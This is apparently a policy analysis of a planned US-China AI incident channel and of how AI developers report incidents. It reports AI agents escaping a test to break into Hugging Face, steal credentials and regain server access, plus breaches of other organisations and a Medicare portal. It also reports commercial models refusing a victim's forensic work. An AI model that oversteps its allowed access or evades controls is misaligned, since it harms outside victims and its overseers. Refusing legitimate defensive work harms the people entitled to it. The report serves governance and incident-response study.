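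Publishing the existence of a line is easy, but it doesn't settle how the line may be used. Milley used a known line, and the dispute was about what he was entitled to promise and who should have been told. Rules for an incident channel could state who may call, what that person can say without asking permission, which officials and specialists must receive a copy, and how soon. Secretary of State William Rogers, who learned of Kissinger's channel on the same day as Smith, complained to Nixon's chief of staff that he did not need to be involved, "but I do have to be informed". A rule requiring that he receive a copy would have kept Rogers informed and still let Kissinger meet Dobrynin alone.

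## What have the United States and China agreed on AI incidents?

The United States and China announced an AI incident channel on 25 and 26 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, but have published no rules for using it. The channel was not yet working in mid-November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Neither government appears to have announced the channel's opening since then.

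This delay alone is not alarming, because the first test message on the Washington-Moscow hotline came almost five months after the Soviets accepted the idea, and the AI channel was only ten weeks old by early December 2026. But the hotline had a detailed public memorandum before it opened, while the American and Chinese governments have so far published only a few sentences about theirs.

### One day in Geneva

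American and Chinese officials first held government-level talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to such talks the previous November, at a summit in California. No second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025.

The American delegation wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI and how each government managed them, and it complained about Chinese misuse of the technology. The Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for AI governance.

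The two governments had also sent different kinds of officials. Technology officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The Chinese delegation included officials from technology ministries, but its leader, Yang Tao, was a specialist in relations with the United States who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. If the Americans asked how Chinese laboratories test a model before release, Yang could take the question home, but he had little reason to get them an answer quickly. The Americans had not come to negotiate about export controls on chips, though Yang could raise the subject.

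The talks probably lapsed mainly for reasons other than the mismatch, since the quarrel over chips and an American election would have made a second round difficult anyway. But the same mismatch would do more harm to an incident channel than it did to a day of general discussion, because an engineer's explanation is useful only if the recipient understands it, and an official's promise is worth more if the recipient can make one in return.

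Six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their readouts, the accounts that each side publishes of a meeting. The statement did not create a channel or a way to check compliance.

### Trade negotiators take over

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials argued that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That is a good argument to make to Americans, but it also gives Chinese officials who read it a reason to say as little as possible.

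The first concrete proposal came on Sunday 20 September, when Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent suggested that their governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks did not cover chip export controls, which had been one of the main disputes in Geneva. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported that the Americans would also ask AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, but that idea seems to have been dropped by the time of the summit.

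Bessent then told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line. He hoped to begin work on protocols for the main risks, including agents that escape control and non-state attackers, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He also said that OpenAI's management, not "a bunch of agents", was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. If his view became policy, an American official on the line could name the company responsible, which would be a better answer than saying that nobody had decided anything.

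Chinese accounts of the weekend were more reserved. Xinhua, the state news agency, listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the American proposal. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that He and Bessent, their countries' lead officials, had held a first dialogue on AI within the trade talks, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva two years earlier, so this dialogue was the first only under that arrangement.

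Moving AI into the trade talks solved the political half of the Geneva problem, because Bessent and He are senior officials responsible for the whole negotiation, and their teams were already in their eighth round of trade talks. But neither is a technical expert, and nobody has announced who the technical counterparts will be. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. The existing institutions are not an obvious match, because the American one is an office of the Commerce Department, while China's AI Safety and Development Association was launched in 2025 as a network of research institutions. Its researchers could explain a fault to the Americans but could not commit the Chinese government to anything.

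Because the channel depends on the trade negotiators, it could be easy to suspend in a dispute over tariffs. China suspended several military contacts in 2022 because of a dispute over Taiwan. The tariff truce between the two countries was due to expire on 10 November, and the leaders extended it by two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The next deadline is therefore in January 2027. The negotiators could reduce the risk of suspension by handing the channel to permanent staff soon.

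### Two names for the same technology

The American announcement is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), released late on Friday 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the relevant parts. Xinhua published China's version within hours, in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

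| | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology** | "super intelligence", or "SI" | artificial intelligence, or AI |
| **Talks** | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" | A dialogue to exchange views on "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| **Next round** | By November | In November |
| **Channel** | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

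The texts agree on substance but use different names for the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. Trump said in November that Xi likes the term, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), but Chinese officials have continued to say "AI".

The difference is mostly harmless because the administration uses "superintelligence" to mean all artificial intelligence. But researchers normally reserve the word for systems far more capable than people in almost every field. A duty officer who knows only that meaning might decide that a program that tests computer networks overnight, like the one in the invented hospital case, doesn't qualify, a mistake that a one-sentence definition would prevent.

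Chinese-language press reports differ on how serious an incident must be for the channel to cover it. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) describes a channel for AI-related *shijian*, an ordinary word for events or incidents. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, describes one for major, sudden incidents. The second version would exclude a fault that spreads slowly, and possibly the near misses that give the most useful warnings.

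Beijing has also had to explain why it accepted a deal so close to American preferences. At a foreign ministry briefing on 28 September, a foreign reporter noted that China had long favoured broad, multilateral AI governance, including ethical guidelines, while Washington wanted something limited to safety and warnings between particular parties. The reporter asked whether China was changing its position. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) records that the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, restated China's support for the United Nations as the main channel. He added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States and, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), linked those talks to a relationship based on respect, fairness and equality. He didn't really answer the question, but China can support both the United Nations and a bilateral warning line. The line requires little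 of China, doesn't stop it promoting the United Nations, and appeals to Beijing because Washington treats China as an equal.

### What the announcements leave out

The announcements do not define "incident" or specify what notifications the channel would carry, and Berkowitz noticed the second gap immediately. Almost eight weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The hospital case shows how each gap could matter.

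| Missing from the texts | Closest public statement | Possible effect in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| **Definition of an incident** | Bessent's proposal covered national security events; he later spoke of "serious incidents" | Officials in State A decide that one hospital is not a matter of national security |
| **Endpoints** | Senior officials have contacted each other directly | A minister takes the call but cannot say which settings the agent changed |
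| **Response time** | None | State B cannot tell a slow answer from a refusal |
| **Developers' duties** | Bessent holds laboratories responsible for their agents | The company spends a day with its lawyers before telling its own government |
| **Action after an alert** | None | State A sends its warning, and the copy in State C keeps running |

Another gap is that Bessent's description seems to make the developer's country responsible for warning the other. According to EconoTimes, he said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving *its* models. But the victim often notices first, as the hospital did, and its government also needs a way to ask about the incident. It is also unclear whose model it is when a company in one country runs software that a company in the other developed and released for anyone to download.

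The governments may have settled some of these points privately, but the people who would have to use the channel, including engineers at private companies, would still need to know what was agreed.

### From New York to Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he warned against illusions, because the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

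Events the following week illustrated his warning. On 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which included a promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. The next day the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, objected to closed and exclusive groupings in AI, but the leaders still met.

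Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi told Trump that their countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, which quotes Xinhua. Trump told the wider summit that AI was almost entirely good but had "some bad elements", and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it. The next day, at the White House, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

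Trump's two statements can be reconciled, since guardrails between two countries are not necessarily "globalist". But his promise gave no details, so it does not fill any of the gaps in the September texts. Those were left to the next round of the dialogue, which UDN reported both sides had confirmed for 27 November, eight days after the leaders met. UDN also reported that their teams had already held several discussions, online and in person, about the agenda and who should attend. By early December, it was not publicly clear whether the round had taken place.

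### Did the leaders agree to keep humans in military decisions?

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached another understanding in Shenzhen, which he called one of the main achievements of the trip. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two versions of it. One is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and the other is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

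These are very different commitments. A ship's defences may shoot down an incoming missile automatically because a human would take too long to decide. The first version would seem to prohibit this, while the second would allow it and would also let software pick hundreds of targets once a commander had approved the campaign. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the administration has not explained whether a human must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

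No written statement released after the talks contained the understanding, according to VOA. The closest Chinese text is Xi's remark about keeping AI under human control, which does not mention the military, and Centrum.cz notes that the foreign ministry's account named no limits on military systems. The leaders may have discussed military decisions privately, or Bessent may have heard a general remark about human control and added the military part himself. For now, the only public evidence of the agreement is one participant's description of it on television. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was much narrower, but it appeared in both governments' readouts, so neither can easily deny having made it.

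Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supports the idea of limits. He told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than an opponent, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless somebody has defined which decisions stay with people. He also thinks researchers have worked out too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war.

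The understanding could discourage honest use of the incident channel. Suppose an armed drone malfunctions and fires on the other country's ship. The country that owns the drone could best reassure the other by saying that no human ordered the attack. Under the broad version of Bessent's claim, saying so would also mean admitting that it broke a promise between the two presidents, which gives it a reason to delay the message or falsely claim that a person ordered the attack. The narrower version avoids most of this problem, since a malfunction isn't an operation that anybody launched.

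### The military memorandum

It would also be unclear which line to use for that drone. At the September summit, the two sides separately agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and crisis prevention between their militaries. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News attributes this to a one-page statement from the Chinese foreign ministry, which gave few details. The memorandum covers military crises whatever their cause, while the AI channel covers AI incidents, most of which will probably begin in a company.

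The two arrangements overlap when a military AI system malfunctions. Defence officials can order forces to hold back, but the people who understand the software may be reachable through the other line, or through neither. The military line also has a poor record, because China has left American calls unanswered in past crises. The simplest solution would be to send the first notice on both lines with the same reference number, so that nobody mistakes the two notices for separate incidents.

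The amended Case-Zablocki Act could require the US government to publish a written text on the AI channel but would probably exempt the military memorandum, so Americans may be able to read only one of the two sets of rules.

### A first step, or as far as they can go?

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, sees the September results as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders' personal relationship. He pointed to the emphasis on working-level contact, military-to-military talks and crisis management. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic immediate goal was to discuss how each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce them. On this view, even exchanging information about recent incidents would be progress.

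Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, is more doubtful. He thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to give anything away. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

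He is probably right about cooperation on the technology itself. Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share the American lead, and said after Shenzhen that China should get only "older chips", if any. But most of the rules the channel still lacks don't require sharing technology. For example, a government could name a duty office or promise to confirm receipt of a message within an hour. If the two sides can't agree even on rules like these, the obstacle is something other than the AI race.

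The AI race matters more when a message has to explain what went wrong, because a useful account of a faulty agent might reveal what the model can do or how the victim detected the agent. Triolo expects the channel to remain useful when relations are tense, but thinks how long it lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

Beijing, for its part, will not accept safety as a reason to hold back its development. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress in AI, and Mao made a similar complaint in November. China would see a proposal to slow down as coming from the country that is ahead and already restricts China's access to chips. A warning channel avoids this objection because it is used only when something has gone wrong or nearly has.

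Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin on 24 November that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would address causes as well as consequences, but they may be harder to agree on because they could delay releases, which neither government wants to do at the other's request. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods does not go that far, because each country could learn how the other tests its models without promising to hold back any of its own.

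## How do AI developers warn one another, their victims and governments?

On 16 July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face announced a break-in. OpenAI contacted it the next day to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. Neither company knew that the intruder was a large group of OpenAI's own agents. They found out three days later, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about what looked like a separate problem. Governments depend on developers to report first, so much of the delay in a warning may come before any official is involved.

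### Who told whom in July 2026

OpenAI's August technical report dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected the agents, blocked them and contacted law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's public notice of 16 July prompted OpenAI to enquire as a customer worried about its own data.

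On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged odd activity in the company's research systems, and within six hours staff began shutting down the cybersecurity test that had caused it. The next day, staff found credentials for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. Its investigation had also turned up the address of an OpenAI server. Each company had part of the explanation, and one exchange was enough to put it together. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

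This account of the contacts comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review the incident independently, but only for 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore ends before the companies first spoke. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a conference talk by OpenAI, dates the first contact to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's report does. Wall Street Journal reporting, relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, supports the interval of roughly ten days between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation.

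Other incidents in 2026 are less well documented. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI agents also got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A dash in the table means that no public date has been found.

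| Incident | Event | Developer discovers it | Private notice | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three organisations (Anthropic)** | From April | — | — | 30 July |
| **Medicare portal (OpenAI)** | 18 June | — | To the Australian government, 10 September | — |
| **Flaw in JFrog's software (OpenAI)** | Agents exploit it on 26 June | 5 July | To JFrog, 6 July | By 5 August |
| **Hugging Face (OpenAI)** | 11–13 July | 20 July | To Hugging Face, 20 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI |

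No comparable dates have turned up for the outside companies breached in Meta's and Google's tests.

### Where the time went

Hugging Face waited nine days for an explanation. OpenAI gave one on the day it made the connection, so nearly all the delay was in detection. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed an agent using the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of a server. They took it offline, rebuilt it, and resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of these signals.

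A hotline to Hugging Face would not have helped on 27 June, because the staff thought they were dealing with an internal matter. The best chance to prevent harm came on 10 July, when the agents collected credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, about nineteen hours before they first got data out of the company's internal systems. OpenAI believes, in hindsight, that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If this estimate of its own tool is right, an engineer could have called Hugging Face in time to cancel the credentials.

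Contact could also have saved time after 16 July. Hugging Face knew by then that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and only a limited number of companies could have built one so capable. If Hugging Face had been able to ask all of them at once whether the agent was theirs, OpenAI might have searched its records three or four days sooner. The two companies did talk on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking about its own data, and apparently nobody raised the possibility that OpenAI was the source. The companies had no routine that required someone to ask.

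The breach had already ended on 13 July, but an earlier answer would have spared Hugging Face some days of investigating an unknown attacker. It might also have helped OpenAI, because on 19 July other agents used material left over from the first attack to regain control of one of its servers.

A victim may also need help with its AI tools. Commercial AI models refused to do some of Hugging Face's forensic work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, according to a statement by the chipmaker Nvidia in Help Net Security's *Tech giants form alliance to put open AI in cyber defenders’ hands* (2026). Hugging Face instead used an openly available model on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions. Nvidia was promoting a new alliance for open models at the time, so it had a reason to stress the refusals. Still, a developer that had verified the victim's identity could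 lift such a block within minutes.

The Medicare case is harder to judge because there is no public date for when anyone at OpenAI first understood what had happened. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days after its agents got in. Its staff reviewed records of old training and test runs after July and may have found the access only then. OpenAI reported it quickly if they found it in early September, but kept quiet for weeks if they found it in July. The Western Journal's *Top Executives Meet to Prepare for 'Catastrophic AI Event' Viewed as 'Inevitible'*, a second-hand account, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, indicated in public testimony that Australian officials would probably never have known if the company had not told them. A victim who has noticed nothing has no reason to call anyone, so the warning has to come from the developer.

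JFrog makes the software on the server that OpenAI's agents took over, and OpenAI told it about the flaw within a day of discovering the damage. The software industry has reported flaws to vendors this way for decades, and most technology companies publish an address for such reports. Reporting a flaw also does the sender little harm, since the flaw is in somebody else's product. Telling a government that your agents have been in its health system is an admission, and there is no comparable custom of doing so.

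### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body launched in July 2023, has the only standing arrangement between leading developers that is publicly known in any detail. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, which the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as the first of its kind. The sharing began among Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

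Members of the Frontier Model Forum share three types of information, according to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026): flaws in models, such as ways to get round their safeguards; threats, meaning attempts to break into models or tamper with them; and "capabilities of concern", which include helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and acting autonomously. A company that receives information may use it only for purposes on an agreed list, such as testing its own models or planning for incidents. It could use a rival's warning to repair a safeguard, for example, but not to improve a product.

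In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of tricks for bypassing safeguards, and safety protocols. The Forum says the exchange led to concrete improvements, but it runs the scheme, and outsiders have little to check its account against.

Even if the scheme works as described, it would not have done much for Hugging Face, which most needed a warning but is not a member. The Forum's agreement covers ongoing sharing, from which members learn. The Forum distinguishes this from the response to a particular incident, which involves the affected parties and happens under time pressure. OpenAI could have used the agreement to tell five large companies what its agents had turned out to be capable of, but it had no obligation to. The Forum wants to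 admit more developers and is exploring ways to share with governments.

On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that AI executives were publicly asking OpenAI how the agents had broken out and how they had justified it. OpenAI promised a report but gave no date. Security teams may have been talking privately, but at least some people in the industry were getting their information from the news.

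No emergency line between executives at rival developers is publicly known as of 2026. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, relaying a report by the news site Axios, describes executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies privately discussing what would happen after a disaster, such as a cyberattack that cuts off water or electricity. The reported planning concerns how politicians and the public would react. The chief executives presumably have each other's phone numbers, and a real back channel would not be in the news. But an engineer on the night shift could use such a channel only if she were allowed to wake the chief executive.

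In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies take in outside evaluators to track their safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do so whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Evaluators could help when a company knows about an incident and says nothing, a problem that a telephone line can't solve. NPR reports that independent researchers discovered further incidents that they say OpenAI knew about and kept quiet. But evaluators can report only what the company's monitoring picks up, and on 12 July they would have known no more than anyone else.

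### Duties to report to governments

California and the European Union already require developers to report some incidents. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act contains the European duty, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to compel companies to meet their legal duties.

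| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A "critical safety incident": injury or death through stolen or uncontrolled models, catastrophic harm, or certain deception of the developer | The same definition | A "serious incident" with one of the most capable general-purpose models, including serious cybersecurity breaches under the code |
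| **Deadline** | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| **Recipient** | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an authority able to act, such as the police | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
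| **Confidentiality** | Exempt from public records requests; the state may pass reports to federal officials and publishes anonymised summaries | Broadly modelled on California's | Officials must protect confidential information, but may share it abroad under agreements |

California's definition may not cover the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents got round controls, but it is debatable whether they deceived anyone or whether breaking into one company shows a higher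 risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so a developer could reasonably decide that it owed none of the three states a report.

Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot tell whether an incident meets these conditions until somebody has investigated it, and the report is supposed to prompt that investigation. They would rather companies reported any event likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, including events with unreleased models. They suggest a simple notice at first and a full account later, so that reporting does not burden engineers during an emergency.

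European law has a different gap, since it may not cover incidents that involve only unreleased models. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The duty to report begins when a company puts a model on the market (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*), and the model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal prototype. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, which may bring the breach within the law. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before release, though not testing in the real world. MLex (2026) reported a debate over which of these describes a model that breaks out of a sealed test, but it would be odd to exempt a developer because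 it had meant the test to stay sealed.

Shorter reporting deadlines would not have helped in July, because OpenAI had disclosed the incident publicly by the 21st. If all three laws had applied and the clock had started on 20 July, its reports would have been due on 23 July in New York, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California. All three deadlines run from discovery, so they give companies no reason to discover incidents sooner, and a company with poor monitoring may have less to report.

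A more basic problem is that none of these rules requires the developer to warn the victim. A report about the July breach would have gone to emergency planners in Sacramento, not to Hugging Face. Victims can at least report what they see, because California's law also lets members of the public submit reports, and these could add to what the developer submits. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes American data on aircraft hitting wildlife, in which air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added details to another 7 per cent that others had already filed. In the July breach, Hugging Face and OpenAI likewise each knew something that the other did not.

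Two objections to stricter reporting duties are fair points about penalties and the content of a first report, but they are weak arguments against a short compulsory notice that something has happened, particularly if the notice carries no legal admission. The European Commission takes the view that its own reports carry no such admission, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The usual objection is that companies will hide problems if honesty brings punishment. Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia makes this argument in Buie-Moltz (2026), *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, calling concealment for fear of automatic penalties or shutdowns the worst scenario. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a tight deadline produces unreliable reports if it is set on the assumption that engineers have already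 found the cause.

### The processor flaws of 2017

When companies find a flaw that affects many firms' products, they often agree on an embargo, keeping the flaw secret until a set date while those affected prepare a fix. The most ambitious embargo covered Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of most modern computer processors that could let one program read another's secrets. Jann Horn, a researcher at Google, reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The chipmakers brought in the companies that write operating systems and run the largest data centres, and they planned to publish on 9 January 2018. But outsiders noticed unexplained changes to the Linux operating system, and a technology news site published the story on 2 January. The companies confirmed it the next day.

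By some measures, the embargo worked. The flaws stayed secret for seven months, and there is no public evidence that criminals used them during that time. Large companies had fixes ready or nearly ready by the end.

But the American government found out from the news. Intel told Congress that it had not informed the government's computer emergency team because it had no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws. It had told some large customers, which the Wall Street Journal reported included the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. At a Senate hearing in July 2018, senators worried that the Chinese government could have learned about the flaws before the American government did, though nobody has shown that it did. Smaller cloud companies were not told either and had to improvise in the first days of January. A federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, whose job includes advising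 the public on such flaws, at first recommended replacing the processors, which hardly anyone could do. It soon changed its advice to installing updates. Its experts had only a few hours to prepare and might have given better advice with more time.

Intel chose whom to tell about the flaw based on who could help repair it. That makes sense for engineering, but it leaves out people who can't help with the repair and must still protect hospitals and power stations. The Frontier Model Forum similarly chose its participants because they were the companies best placed to build technical solutions.

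Telling governments early carries a serious risk, because their intelligence agencies collect flaws in order to use them. A developer that tells Washington about a weakness shared by every leading model may be giving it a means of attack, and customers in other countries will want to know why their governments heard later. Telling a civilian agency that defends networks, a few weeks before publication, would reduce this risk but not remove it. If an AI agent is already inside somebody's network, it makes no sense to delay warning the victim, even briefly.

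### How nuclear operators learn from each other

In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that built it urged his colleagues to send new instructions to other plants with the same design, but they didn't. Eighteen months later, the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, at nearly full power, and about half the core melted.

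American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within the year, largely so that news of a near miss at one plant would reach all the others. The institute collects reports of events, picks out the significant ones and sends the lessons to every operator. It also sends teams of experienced staff to inspect each plant about every two years. The inspection reports and grades are confidential, but chief executives hear one another's results at a closed annual meeting, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Executives whose plants get bad grades therefore face embarrassment in front of their peers and higher premiums.

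Unplanned reactor shutdowns in the United States fell steeply over the next two decades. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the government regulator also became much stricter after 1979, so it is hard to say how much. Confidentiality clearly has limits. INPO had privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years when the regulator learned that operators slept on duty and shut it down in 1987. The owner's two top executives left only after INPO sent the company's board a scathing letter in 1988. INPO's inspections also did not prevent acid from eating almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid at Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve. Workers discovered the damage in 2002.

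Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because a serious accident at one nuclear plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers are in a somewhat similar position, as the calls for a slowdown after July suggest. But most utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so a frank account of a stuck valve gave a plant in another state no commercial advantage. An account of how an AI agent did something remarkable could help a rival developer build a better agent.

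INPO also never had to hold operators accountable alone. Nuclear operators must notify the regulator of serious events within one, four or eight hours, depending on the type, and the regulator publishes most of these notices. Wei and Heim, who studied nine industries including nuclear power, found that few reporting systems combine learning with accountability, because people won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. They suggest the two may need separate systems. AI developers have begun to build a confidential system through the Forum, but the public system still consists of narrow laws with deadlines measured in days.

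### Antitrust

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and they can make such an agreement by exchanging sensitive information. The usual concern is prices, but AI developers also compete on model capabilities and release timing, and a frank conversation about an incident can easily touch on both.

A developer might warn a rival that one of its agents has escaped and that it has stopped a training run as a result. If the rival then promises to hold back its own new model until the first company has caught up, the two have arguably agreed not to compete for a while, and their customers will wait longer for a better product. This risk is plausible. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said publicly that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had "made pacing agreements between U.S. labs more viable",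 NPR reported. He meant this as good news, and many people who fear advanced AI would agree, but a competition lawyer would ask who had authorised such agreements.

Developers can defend themselves against an antitrust claim by arguing that a warning about a specific danger makes products safer without leaving customers worse off. American courts generally judge exchanges of information by their effects, so the purpose and the safeguards matter. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. In 2015 Congress exempted companies that share information about cyber threats for defensive purposes, but it let the law lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 and then renewed it only for short periods. The exemption also covers only cyber threats, which include an AI agent attacking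 a network but may not include a model that learns to deceive its testers.

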